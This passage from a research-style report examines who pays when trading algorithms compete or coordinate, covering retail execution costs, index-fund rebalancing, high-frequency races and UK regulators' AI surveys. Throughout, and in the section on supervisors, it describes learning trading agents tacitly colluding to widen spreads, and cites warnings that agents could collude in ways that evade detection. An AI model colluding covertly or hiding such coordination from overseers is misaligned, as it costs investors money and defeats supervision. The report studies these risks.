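Drivers paid the higher margins and had fewer ways to avoid them than investors have, because a driver cannot offer a price and wait for a petrol station to accept it. Two stations in a small town also face less competition than market makers in a large company's shares, so the 28% increase does not predict what would happen in financial markets.

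### What is missing from securities markets

No study appears to identify coordination among learning agents in a live securities market. Han cites the Nasdaq case as a reason to worry about market-making programs, but that case shows only that spreads can stay wide for years in a market with many dealers, not that programs would learn to keep them wide.

The German study's design would be hard to repeat. Public market data seldom identify the firm behind an order, and a trading firm may introduce a new program in thousands of shares at once, leaving no comparison group. Researchers would need confidential records that identify firms, and the date each firm began using a learning program. They could then check whether spreads widened only in shares where all the main market makers had adopted one.

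Accidents could help distinguish punishment from habit. If a fault made one firm quote unusually narrow spreads for an hour, the episode would resemble the forced-deviation test that Tran and Yu used. Rivals that matched the narrow quotes during that hour would be competing normally, but if they kept their spreads unusually narrow for some time after the firm returned to normal, that would suggest punishment.

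## Trading records of retail investors

The Nasdaq settlement paid investors without establishing what each had lost. Records from Taiwan's stock exchange allow a more exact account. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading history of every investor there from 1995 to 1999, with data that identified each as an individual or some kind of institution.

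Individual investors in Taiwan as a group lost 3.8 percentage points of return a year by trading, and their losses equalled 2.2% of the country's gross domestic product. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year, and foreign institutions took nearly half of that profit.

The researchers measured trading losses by tracking the shares that individuals bought and sold. If the shares they sold later outperformed those they bought, the difference was a loss to them and a gain to whoever had traded with them. Market-timing losses came from moving money into or out of shares at the wrong time. The table applies the study's proportions to a portfolio of $100,000.

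| Type of loss | Share of total | Loss per year | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading losses | 27% | $1,026 | Institutions |
| Commissions | 32% | $1,216 | Brokers |
| Transaction tax | 34% | $1,292 | The government |
| Market timing | 7% | $266 | Institutions |

Institutions received about a third of what individuals lost. Virtually all of the trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade at once, rather than from orders where individuals named a price and waited.

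Barber and colleagues measured only total losses, and their data predate trading programs that learn. A study of who pays for coordination among trading programs could follow the same steps, but it would also have to separate the loss that coordination adds from the total.

US public data do not identify investors, so researchers must infer which trades are retail. In *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the usual method on 85,000 retail trades they had placed themselves. The method identified only 35% of them as retail, and it confused purchases with sales in 28% of the trades it identified.

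### Identical orders at different prices

Most US retail orders for shares never reach an exchange. A broker such as Robinhood or Fidelity sends them to a wholesaler, a firm that fills the orders by trading with the customers itself and earns part of the spread. Two wholesalers, Citadel Securities and Virtu, handle more than 70% of retail orders, according to *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape* (Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner, 2023).

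A wholesaler must at least match the best price quoted on any exchange. If it does better, the difference is called price improvement. Many wholesalers also pay brokers for sending them orders, a practice known as payment for order flow.

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, opened six accounts at five brokers and placed the same orders in them at the same time. Over five and a half months they made 85,000 trades worth $16 million, mostly in lots of about $100, selling each purchase roughly 30 minutes later. The next table scales their average costs up to $1,000 of shares, excluding commissions and any change in share value between purchase and sale.

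| Account | Payment to broker per 100 shares | Cost of buying and selling $1,000 of shares |
|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 10 cents | $0.72 |
| E*Trade | 18 cents | $1.97 |
| Fidelity | None | $2.34 |
| Robinhood | 22 cents | $3.14 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | Not available | $4.44 |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | None | $4.62 |
| No price improvement | | $6.19 |

Neither payment for order flow nor the choice of wholesaler explains much of this. Fidelity takes no payment for order flow, yet its customers paid more than those of two brokers that do. TD Ameritrade's orders got better prices than Robinhood's, by 22.5% of the quoted spread on average, and the gap was the same when both orders went to the same wholesaler.

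Schwarz and colleagues think wholesalers may be charging according to each broker's customers. Some brokers' customers are better informed, and others tend to buy the same shares at the same time, leaving the wholesaler with a position that is hard to unwind. The researchers could not see each broker's orders, but they could see the balance of buying and selling around their own trades. Price improvement varied with that balance by 31–36% of the spread, slightly more than it did between the best and worst accounts.

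If that explanation is right, some of the difference between brokers would remain even under full competition. Retail investors who crowd into a share would pay more for the same reason that noise traders in Kyle's model lose more when they trade together.

### Whether wholesalers compete

Cost differences between wholesalers serving the same broker are harder to explain by customer type. *Who is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to about 150,000 trades, ending in May 2023. For a given broker, the gap between the most and least expensive wholesalers was 42% to 151% of the broker's average cost, and expensive wholesalers tended to stay expensive.

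About two-thirds of the brokers hardly reacted. They gave each wholesaler a fixed share of their orders, and the more expensive wholesalers tended to get larger shares. Huang and colleagues calculate that sending every order to the previous month's cheapest wholesaler would have cut costs by 34% on average, assuming wholesalers did not change their prices in response.

When Jane Street began competing for Robinhood's orders in early 2022, the existing wholesalers cut their costs to customers by an average of 14%, which suggests that they had been charging more than they needed to.

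Dyhrberg and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion using the monthly reports that wholesalers and exchanges must file. Brokers sent more orders to wholesalers that had charged less, and the two largest wholesalers charged the least. In the published version of 2025, they find that Jane Street's entry raised costs across the market because the existing wholesalers lost some of their economies of scale.

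Both accounts may be right about the orders they cover. The monthly reports left out orders of fewer than 100 shares, while nearly all of the experimental orders were that small. A broker may watch large orders closely and neglect small ones. Jane Street also started with different brokers at different times, so a price cut at one broker could easily go unnoticed in a market-wide average. For the small orders that many retail investors place, the experiment is the better evidence, although the 14% comes from a single broker.

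Weak competition does not require coordination. Huang and colleagues can explain the price differences with a model in which brokers find it costly to switch wholesalers and each wholesaler sets its own price. The wholesalers resemble the Nasdaq dealers whose captive customers gave them little reason to narrow spreads. Wholesalers that had settled on a common price would be unlikely to charge the same broker such different amounts, though they could be avoiding one another's customers in some less visible way.

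### A better price than a wide spread

Wholesalers have a good argument that their system protects retail investors. Retail orders carry less information than other orders, so they cost less to fill. Dyhrberg and colleagues found that prices moved against wholesalers 31% less than against traders on exchanges. If a share was quoted at $50.00 for sellers and $50.10 for buyers, a typical retail customer bought at $50.088 and sold at $50.012. They estimate that moving retail orders to exchanges would cost retail investors close to $1 billion a month, and that institutions would gain from trading alongside less informed people.

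Critics of payment for order flow reply that the exchange price is a poor benchmark, because sending retail orders elsewhere makes it worse. Çetin and Danilova (2023) describe this as the main argument for banning the practice. In the earlier example of a share that will be worth $101 or $99, competing market makers sell at $100.20 when two of every ten traders are informed. If four of the eight ordinary traders are retail customers whose brokers start using wholesalers, two of the six traders left on the exchange are informed, and the price there rises to $100.33.

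A wholesaler that now sells to retail customers at $100.28 can report 5 cents of price improvement, even though those customers are paying 8 cents more than before. None of them is informed, so wholesalers that competed fully would sell to them at $100.00 plus costs. The customers are therefore paying up to 28 cents more than they would under full competition, and the reported price improvement doesn't reflect this loss. With full competition, they would pay up to 20 cents less than they did before the separation. Whether the separation protects retail customers depends on how hard wholesalers compete.

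Hu and Murphy (2023), in *Competition for Retail Order Flow and Market Quality*, found wider spreads and less price improvement where wholesalers filled more orders themselves, especially in stocks where a few wholesalers dominated. Evidence from restrictions on wholesalers during the SEC's tick-size trial and from wholesaler outages during the "meme stock" frenzy supports their view that this practice widened spreads.

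Another problem with the benchmark is that retail investors tend to trade when trading is expensive. Dyhrberg and colleagues found that the quoted spread was 33% wider for a typical retail order than for a typical institutional one. The average price improvement of 24% only roughly offsets that difference.

The official best price has also traditionally excluded most orders of fewer than 100 shares. Acadian's *Enhanced competition for retail orders promotes transparency, better prices* gives the example of a share officially offered at $10.02 while someone on an exchange is offering 99 shares at $10.01. A wholesaler that sells at $10.019 beats the official price, but the customer could have paid 0.9 cents less per share.

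The amount wholesalers keep after prices have moved is a better measure than price improvement. Dyhrberg and colleagues found that wholesalers keep more per share than traders who post prices on exchanges. They attribute the difference to competition on exchanges from investors who post prices to fill their own orders and do not need to earn the spread. This is plausible, but the amount kept includes both costs and profit, so it does not show how much is markup.

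In 2022 the SEC proposed auctions in which wholesalers and other traders would compete for individual retail orders. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others listed in Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025). A year later it proposed ending the rule against trading at a worse price than the best quote, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Citadel Securities objected that this could hurt retail investors. Without the rule, retail investors would depend more on their brokers' duty to seek the best price, and evidence on small orders suggests that many brokers do not seek it very actively.

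### The higher cost of options

Options cost retail investors far more to trade than shares. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya found in *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers* (2023) that retail investors favour cheap options that expire within a week, with an average spread of 12.6%, and lose money on average. At that spread, someone who buys $1,000 worth of options and sells them immediately at the quoted prices loses $126. The same trade in shares would have cost $4.62 through the most expensive account in the share experiment.

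Brokers have a reason to encourage options trading. Ernst and Spatt (2022) found in *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice* that brokers receive small payments for orders in shares and large ones for orders in options on individual companies. Dyhrberg and colleagues note in their review of the research that customers also get less price improvement on options.

That review also cites Bryzgalova and colleagues, who argue that options market makers do not behave competitively. But the 12.6% is a total cost, and other factors can contribute to it. Market makers have to hedge options whose value can change quickly, and a spread of a few cents is a large percentage of a cheap option's price. Investors can also lose the full price of an option that expires worthless, however narrow the spread was.

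### A program that bets against chart readers

The most direct evidence on AI and retail investors concerns their beliefs rather than the prices they get. *Wisdom or Whims?* (Chen, Peng and Zhou, 2024) analysed 77 million messages posted between 2012 and 2022 on StockTwits, a social network for investors. The researchers used GPT-4 to label a sample, then trained a smaller model on those labels to find the rest of the posts about chart patterns.

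The study compared the posts with forecasts from a neural network that other researchers had trained on images of price charts. Buying the shares forecast to rise and betting against the others earned 10.2% a year. The table shows how shares performed, relative to similar ones, when the network's forecasts matched the chart readers' views and when they didn't.

| | Network expected a rise | Network expected a fall |
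|---|---|---|
| Chart readers optimistic | −1.2% a year | −8.2% a year |
| Chart readers pessimistic | +5.2% a year | +2.4% a year |

Following the network only when it disagreed with the chart readers earned 13.4% a year, while following it only when they agreed lost 3.7%, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who followed the chart readers would therefore have lost 13.4% a year when the two disagreed and much less, if anything, when they agreed.

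Other retail investors gained. A portfolio that followed the mood of posts not about charts earned 5.3% a year, and one that followed the network only when it agreed with those posts earned 16.0%. Posts about company fundamentals, such as earnings, were the ones that predicted returns correctly. In a 2025 version whose introduction does not mention the network, Chen and colleagues report that chart-based opinions did worst among inexperienced users and those with short investment horizons.

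These returns are hypothetical, calculated before trading costs and without anyone's account records. Retail buying did rise when posts were optimistic, so the posts probably reflect real trades. But the researchers do not know which firms, if any, trade on forecasts like the network's, and they cannot tell from a hypothetical return of 13.4% a year how many dollars chart readers lost.

Chen and colleagues see their results as support for the theory of Dou and colleagues, in which information-insensitive investors include chart readers, but the match is loose. Optimism in chart-based posts was associated with sudden rushes of buyers into a share on Robinhood. This looks more like noise traders buying together than like information-insensitive investors, who steadily buy when the price is below its long-run average. The difference matters because, in the simulations with many information-insensitive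 investors, those investors, not noise traders, bore all of the added loss.

### Why the added loss is still unknown

None of these researchers could observe the same market with the algorithms competing, so none can say how much coordination added to retail losses. Kyle's model gives only a rough sense of scale. In it, coordination accounts for about 6% of what noise traders lose to a full cartel of two speculators, and about 43% of what they lose to a full cartel of ten. If all the trading losses in the Taiwan example had gone to such a cartel, coordination would have accounted for between $59 and $436 of the $1,026. The trading records would look much the same if there had been no coordination and the added loss were zero.

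Jane Street's arrival at Robinhood is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. A 14% cut in Robinhood's average cost would save a customer about 44 cents on $1,000 of shares bought and sold. But a new rival can push prices down even if nobody was coordinating, so the 44 cents measures the value of an extra competitor. To isolate coordination, researchers would need a case where the wholesalers' pricing programs changed while the number of wholesalers and the brokers' habits stayed the same.

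## Trading costs of index funds, other institutions and slower market makers

Many people who never place an order still pay trading costs, because a fund trades with their savings. An index fund is exposed because it has to trade at times others can predict, and because the rest of the time it holds shares at prices other investors have set.

In an interview on *Episode 355* of the investing podcast Rational Reminder, the finance researcher Marco Sammon divides an index fund's trades into two groups. When savers add or withdraw money, the fund buys or sells a little of everything it holds. When the market changes, for example because a company joins the index or issues new shares, the fund has to change its mix of shares. These rebalancing trades come to about 8–10% of a typical fund's portfolio each year.

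Index providers usually announce a new member several days ahead and add it at the closing price on a fixed date. A fund that buys at that close matches the index exactly. If other traders have pushed the price up 5% by then, the fund and the index both start from the higher price, so savers who compare the two see no cost.

### What a change in the index costs

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to measure how far a share's price moves between the announcement of an index change and the change itself. In a 2011 study covering 1990 to 2005, Antti Petajisto found that shares joining the S&P 500 rose by an average of 8.8%, and those leaving fell by 15.1%. He estimated that this cost S&P 500 funds at least 0.21–0.28% of their value a year, or $21–28 for every $10,000 a saver held. For the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, the figure was $38–77.

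Greenwood and Sammon (2025) found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that the average price jump for shares joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% over the past decade. If new members made up 2% of the index's value each year, the annual cost of the jump to an index fund would have fallen from about $15 to less than $2 per $10,000 held.

One reason is that many new members now come from S&P's index of mid-sized companies. When a company moves up, funds that follow the mid-sized index sell the shares that S&P 500 funds need. *The Disappearing Index Effect* reports that in the late 2010s, shares of companies that moved up fell by 2.3% on average, while those of companies that joined directly rose by 2.2%.

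Another possible reason, less reassuring for savers, is that index changes have become easier to predict. Traders may buy before the announcement, and a measurement that starts at the announcement misses any rise they cause. A 2024 study from the fund manager Dimensional, summarised by the investment blog Alpha Architect, starts earlier and leaves out companies that moved between sister indexes. Across ten US indexes from 2014 to 2023, prices moved against the funds by more than 4% in the 20 trading days before a change, then moved back by 5.7% over the next month. The reversal matters because a price that rises and stays up may reflect good news about the company. Dimensional competes with index funds, so it has an interest in the result.

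ETF Stream's *Rebalancing costs are silent killer of ETF returns* reports a much smaller reversal in research by Sida Li. Prices rose by 0.67% in the five days before a change and fell by 0.20% in the 20 days after it.

Li also compared Vanguard and BlackRock funds that follow the same indexes. BlackRock's funds traded strictly on the index's schedule, while Vanguard's made some of their trades earlier or later without revealing when. The Vanguard funds gained 0.073% a year from this, or $7.30 per $10,000. This estimate is more direct than one based on a price jump because it compares what each group of savers earned. However, it covers only the part of the cost that Vanguard avoided.

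Cost estimates for a single stock added to an index can be far larger. *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025) finds that waiting for the closing price on the day of the change costs hundreds of basis points (hundredths of a percent) more than buying gradually. If the extra cost were 3% and the stocks added each year made up 2% of the index, savers would lose 0.06% a year, or $6 per $10,000.

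So the cost of index changes has probably fallen for large US companies since Petajisto's study, but it may still be substantial elsewhere. NTU's *Timing is Everything* (2025) reports that traders still profit from changes to MSCI's global indexes, and earn more in Asia-Pacific and emerging markets than in North America.

### What would happen if early buyers held back

None of these estimates is evidence of coordination. Traders who buy ahead of an index change act on public announcements or good guesses. Competition among them helps the funds, because the more shares they offer at the close, the less the price has to rise.

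Coordination would reduce that help. Suppose index funds must buy $1 billion of a company's shares at the close, and the price would jump by 3% if nobody had bought early to sell to them. Each third of the order that early buyers can supply reduces the jump by one percentage point. For simplicity, assume that early buying does not move the price.

| Two early buyers | Part of the order they supply | Price jump | Cost to index funds | Early buyers' profit |
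|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Two-thirds | 1% | $10 million | $6.7 million |
| Hold back together | Half | 1.5% | $15 million | $7.5 million |

The funds lose an extra $5 million, but the early buyers gain only $0.8 million of it. The other $4.2 million goes to anyone else who sells at the close. The funds' savers would bear the added loss, which would not appear in any comparison between the funds and their index.

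### Buying when companies sell

Sammon and John Shim studied a different cost in *Index Rebalancing and Stock Market Composition*. Companies tend to issue shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low. An index fund that owns 5% of every company has to buy 5% of any new shares and sell when a company buys shares back, so it often trades against someone who knows more about the company.

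Sammon and Shim (2024) found in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?* that when index funds are net buyers, companies supply nearly one share for every share the funds buy. The seller in these trades is therefore usually not a trading firm. Much of the companies' supply seems to come from paying employees in shares. Most other institutions trade in the same direction as the index funds.

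Sammon and Shim estimated the cost by comparing ordinary indexes with hypothetical ones that respond more slowly to share issues, buybacks and new listings. Alpha Architect quotes their 2026 results: trading in response to these changes reduces an index's return by 0.46–0.69% a year, and a slower index recovers about 0.50%. That recovery is about $50 a year on $10,000, roughly ten times a typical index fund's fee.

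In a 2025 version of the study, switching from quarterly to annual rebalancing added an average of 0.25% a year to returns, but the effect ranged from −0.02% to 0.51% depending on the decade. Sammon says the slower index would have trailed by 0.20–0.25% in 1999, when technology shares kept rising after companies issued them. Few fund managers would risk their jobs by falling that far behind.

Trades that only followed savers' deposits and withdrawals had no detectable effect on returns in the 2025 version. This makes sense because a fund that buys a little of everything is not picking the companies that have chosen to sell. But the test measures later returns, not the spread, which the fund also pays on these trades.

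Part of the $50 is also a missed gain rather than a loss. Suppose a company has 10 million shares, each worth $9 but trading at $10, and sells 1 million new ones at $10. All 11 million shares are then worth about $9.09 each. An index fund that owned 10% of the company buys 100,000 of the new shares and overpays by about $91,000. But its original million shares gain the same amount, about 9 cents each, because other buyers overpaid too. The fund breaks even, while a slower fund with the same original holding that bought no new shares would be about $91,000 ahead.

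The fund gets no such compensation on a new listing, because it did not own the company before. Sammon says the average newly listed share rises by 40% between its offering price and its entry into the index that Vanguard's total-market fund follows, about four days later. Investors who received shares in the offering collect that gain. Much of it may reflect how low companies set their offering prices, so it is not all a cost of indexing.

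The main problem here is adverse selection, and it would remain if every trading program in the market competed fully.

### A small rate on a large fund

How much any extra trading cost harms an investor depends mainly on how much the investor trades:

yearly cost = value traded per year × added cost per dollar traded

Suppose coordination adds one cent to trading costs for every $100 traded, or 0.01%, and that an index fund trades 10% of its value a year, an active fund trades 100%, and a retail trader buys and sells the whole account once a month.

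| Investor | Holdings | Value traded per year | Added cost per year | Added cost per $10,000 held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 million | $0.10 |
| Active fund | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 million | $1 |
| Frequent retail trader | $10,000 | $240,000 | $24 | $24 |

The index fund loses the most in total, but its savers would not notice a loss of ten cents. The retail trader loses 240 times as much per dollar held. A court adding up damages would start with the index fund, while a regulator worried about hardship would start with the retail trader.

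Real investors do not all face the same added cost per trade. An active fund's orders are large enough to move the price, so a higher price impact might cost it five times as much per dollar traded as the table assumes, or $5 per $10,000 held. An index fund that buys at the same moment as its rivals could also pay more, but even at ten times the table's rate, its savers would lose only $1 per $10,000 held, or $100 million in total.

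Estimates of actual costs show the same contrast. According to *Investor Alert*, Dimensional calculates that index changes cost investors in S&P 500 funds $226 million a year. Those funds hold several trillion dollars, so the loss is less than $1 a year for every $10,000 invested. This is far below the other estimates, partly because researchers disagree about how much of a price rise to count as a cost.

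### Holding shares at other people's prices

An index fund is also exposed through the shares it already owns. If speculators hold back, prices reflect less of what they know. In the earlier example, A and B know that a $100 share will be worth $101. The price in Kyle's market rises to an average of $100.67 if they compete, but only $100.50 if they form a cartel.

A fund that neither buys nor sells that day loses nothing from the missing 17 cents, because it will still own a share worth $101 when the news comes out. A fund that buys saves 17 cents a share, and one that sells loses 17 cents. After bad news, the effects reverse. If a fund's trades are unrelated to the news, these gains and losses average out, although the fund still pays for any increase in price impact.

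However, a long-term holder can lose indirectly, because less informative prices can lead companies to make worse investment decisions, and an index fund owns part of nearly all those companies. If this lowered the value of a $1 trillion fund's holdings by 0.01%, its savers would lose $100 million, ten times the trading cost in the table. The size of this effect is unknown. It could be larger than everything else an index fund loses to coordination, or too small to matter.

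Prices that stay wrong for longer also give companies more opportunities to sell overpriced shares, which would raise the cost that Sammon and Shim describe.

### Large orders that other traders can detect

Like index funds, institutions that keep a fixed mix of shares and bonds lose money because the timing of their trades is predictable: they have to sell shares after share prices rise. Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, found that when funds hold too much in shares, their selling lowers share returns by 0.17% over the next day. They estimate that current rebalancing practices cost investors about $16 billion a year, and that some traders profit by selling first.

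Active funds try to be less predictable. A fund that wants to buy $2 million of a company's shares usually splits the order into many small ones spread over several hours. Fast trading firms may still notice the pattern.

van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, followed 5,136 orders by four large institutions in 30 Swedish shares between 2011 and 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million and consisted of 156 separate trades. The exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade, so the researchers could see what ten fast trading firms were doing at the same time.

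The fast firms at first sold while an institution was buying. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, they began buying too. To check whether both groups were reacting to the same market conditions, van Kervel and Menkveld looked at similar periods when none of the four institutions was trading. The fast firms still sold into rising prices, but they did not switch to buying.

When fast firms traded in the same direction as an institution by one standard deviation more than usual, the institution's order cost $4,480 more, about 0.2% of an average order, and the fast firms earned $850 more. The institution's extra cost was more than five times the fast firms' extra profit, so most of the money presumably went to other people who sold at the higher price.

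The $4,480 probably overstates the harm, because fast firms joined the orders that carried the most information, and those prices would have risen anyway as the news came out. van Kervel and Menkveld make no claim about cause. They also note that fast firms may lose money when they first take the other side of an order and recover it later by trading in the same direction as long orders. In that case, large institutions would be paying for better prices on small orders, including those of retail investors.

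A Canadian rule change that reduced fast firms' activity gives better evidence of cause. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) found that spreads widened after the change but institutions' trades moved prices less, especially for the best-informed institutions. An investor with a small order mainly pays the spread, so the change raised the cost of small orders and lowered the cost of large, informed ones.

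Much of the fast firms' activity had been ordinary market making. A firm that sells 1,000 shares to an institution wants to buy 1,000 back soon afterwards, so it competes with the rest of the institution's order. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute two-thirds of the fast firms' competition with institutional orders to this inventory management, and one-third to firms detecting an order and deliberately following it.

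Both studies concern speed and information, and coordination might reverse the effect they describe. Fast firms that detect an informed order are like speculators with the same news. If they compete to trade on it, they push the price to its new level sooner and leave the institution less profit. If they coordinated by holding back, an informed institution could finish its order more cheaply, and, as in Kyle's model, the people on the other side of the trade would lose more. An active fund could therefore gain from coordination when it has good information and lose when it trades only because savers have withdrawn money.

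### Races to trade at an outdated price

Market makers also lose money to faster firms. Suppose a market maker offers a share in London at £10.00 when news from Chicago makes it worth £10.02. Several firms see the news at almost the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while the others try to buy. If one of their orders reaches the exchange first, the market maker loses 2p per share.

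Ordinary market records show only the winner of a race between traders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2022) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. It defines a race as at least two participants trying to trade or cancel in the same share at the same price, typically within about 200 millionths of a second, with some succeeding and others failing.

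NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) counts 71,000 races a day across the 350 shares in the study. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. A race was worth only about £2 to the winner.

Race profits equalled 0.0053% of the value traded outside races. If ordinary trades bear the whole cost, a retail investor pays about 5 cents on a $1,000 order and a fund pays $530 on a $10 million order. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households saving for retirement need not worry about the cost. The total is still large, at about £60 million a year in Britain and perhaps $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined, and these estimates assume that other countries'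 markets resemble London's.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against outdated prices but had posted only 42% of those prices. The other 58% came from everyone else, including slower market makers and institutions that post a price and wait. When a new, attractive price had appeared just before the race, the share posted by participants outside the top six rose to 71%. This fits a theory in which fast firms quickly trade against attractive prices posted by funds' own trading programs.

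### Who pays for the slower firm's losses

A slower market maker that knows it will lose some races can charge other customers more. Suppose two of every ten trades it makes are with race winners and cost it 2 cents a share. It breaks even if it earns half a cent a share on the other eight, so a customer who buys 100 shares pays an extra 50 cents.

In the model that Aquilina and colleagues use, customers pay the same amount whether a fast or a slow market maker fills their order. A fast firm can cancel some of its outdated prices in time, which lowers its losses. But it can also profit by racing to trade against other firms' outdated prices, and it gives up that chance when the outdated price is its own. These two effects offset each other exactly, so at the spread where a slow firm breaks even, a fast firm does equally well by posting prices or racing.

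The London records fit this account. Traders who posted prices lost money in races and made a little on other trades, whether or not they were among the fastest. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, or by 7–42% under other definitions of a race. Holding auctions at frequent, fixed intervals could end the races, because arriving a millionth of a second earlier would give no advantage.

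A slow firm that underestimates how often it will lose a race bears the loss itself, at least until it reprices. The same is true in the theory of market makers facing a cartel. A fund that posts a price may never recover such a loss, because it has no other customers to charge.

Races are a form of competition, but coordination among the fast firms would not necessarily help slower ones. If six fast firms agreed to take turns, they would save money on technology, but slow firms would lose just as much. Slow firms would benefit only if the fast firms agreed not to trade against outdated prices, which would also help the slow firms' customers by narrowing spreads.

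The London figures also provide an indirect check for coordination among the firms that post prices. Together, the published proportions imply that prices moved against whoever had posted them by about 107% of the spread they earned. Posting prices therefore lost money on average, even before costs, which leaves little room for a cartel's markup. But that average includes patient investors, who do not need to earn the spread, and ignores any payments from the exchange, so some market makers may have done better. The figures also cover only large British companies in 2015, and spreads on less heavily traded shares could still include a markup.

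## What supervisors have found and whether losers can recover their money

Outside researchers rarely know which firm placed an order, but supervisors can demand that information. No supervisor appears to have reported a case of learning agents coordinating in a live securities market, perhaps partly because few such agents trade there yet.

### How much learning agents trade today

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises Britain's markets, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey on the subject. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of firms that completed the full survey use AI agents to support decisions that people still control. Some 46% let agents act within set limits, 22% allow conditional autonomy, and 2% allow broad autonomy.

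Fewer than a tenth of firms expect agents to execute trades within a year, according to a Financial Times story summarised by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

About 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2% is about two firms, and those two may not trade at all. But the number of firms is a poor measure of their influence in a market where a few do most of the trading. Six firms won 82% of the races on the London Stock Exchange, so two firms like those would have a large effect.

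Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while. They have an interest in that forecast, but the survey is consistent with it. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes the use of autonomous AI in trading and execution as limited.

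AI trading may be further along in prediction markets, where people bet on events. On the Atlanta Fed's conference panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky described people using AI to write and continually revise betting programs. He said that profitable opportunities in these markets disappear as quickly as they emerge. This suggests that the programs compete. He thought AI's presence in financial markets generally was still small, but in his simulations trading began to synchronise once AI made up about 6% of the market.

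### Choosing a trade and carrying it out

Some trading agents decide what to buy or sell. An execution agent receives an order, such as one to trade 10,000 shares by the end of the day, and decides when to send each piece.

The Nasdaq order type that the SEC approved in 2023 trades halfway between the best buying and selling prices, after a wait measured in thousandths of a second. Nasdaq's learning program adjusts only the length of the wait. The investor chooses which share to trade, whether to buy or sell, and how many, so the approval is weak evidence that programs capable of coordinating are already trading.

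A bank's assurance that AI does not decide its trades also does not rule out coordination. The speculators that Dou and colleagues simulated only learn how aggressively to trade on a given signal, which a firm could describe as execution. Two programs selling for different clients can also learn to slow down together, as in the simulations of Lillo and Macrì. To find out whether coordination is possible, a supervisor would have to ask whether a program learns from profits and controls the size, timing or price of orders.

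### What the warnings rest on

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the European Central Bank's forum in June 2026 that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and might now be doubling faster still (*Agents of change*, 2026). But firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

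Breeden of the Bank of England feared that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make prices more volatile in a crisis. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, stresses that the danger comes from agents behaving identically, even if none of them profits. The Bank is studying this risk through simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. The losers would probably be people forced to sell while prices are low, including the agents' own clients.

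Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has also warned about collusion. His 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), considered how AI models might threaten financial stability. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his concern that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). If liquidity did dry up, anyone who had to trade would bear the cost.

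In his paper for the European Central Bank, Goldstein relies on simulations because no data show which traders use which algorithms. He expects coordination to hurt trend followers and to make markets less liquid and prices less informative.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed, the economist Brunnermeier (2026) thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its risks, but he also describes an adverse scenario that he calls speculative. In it, AI traders learn to anticipate human traders, who cannot work out why the AI traders moved the price. Human traders then hesitate to buy when prices fall, and less sophisticated investors may withdraw or move to markets that exclude AI. Part of their loss would come from trades they never make, which records of trading profits would not show.

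Goldstein and Brunnermeier both rely on the simulations of Dou and colleagues, so their papers should not count as independent confirmation of those results. The Bank of England is also using simulated markets, to study AI portfolio managers in its Project Logos. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter.

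### Trading halts and other proposals

Breeden said the Bank and its partners were considering whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI. This control would cover the whole market. European rules that Britain inherited already require each firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its own outstanding orders at once.

A trading halt could spare an investor from selling at the bottom of a crash, but it would also stop someone who needs cash that day from selling. It would not help a customer who pays a cent too much on every ordinary day, because a steady markup gives nobody a reason to halt trading.

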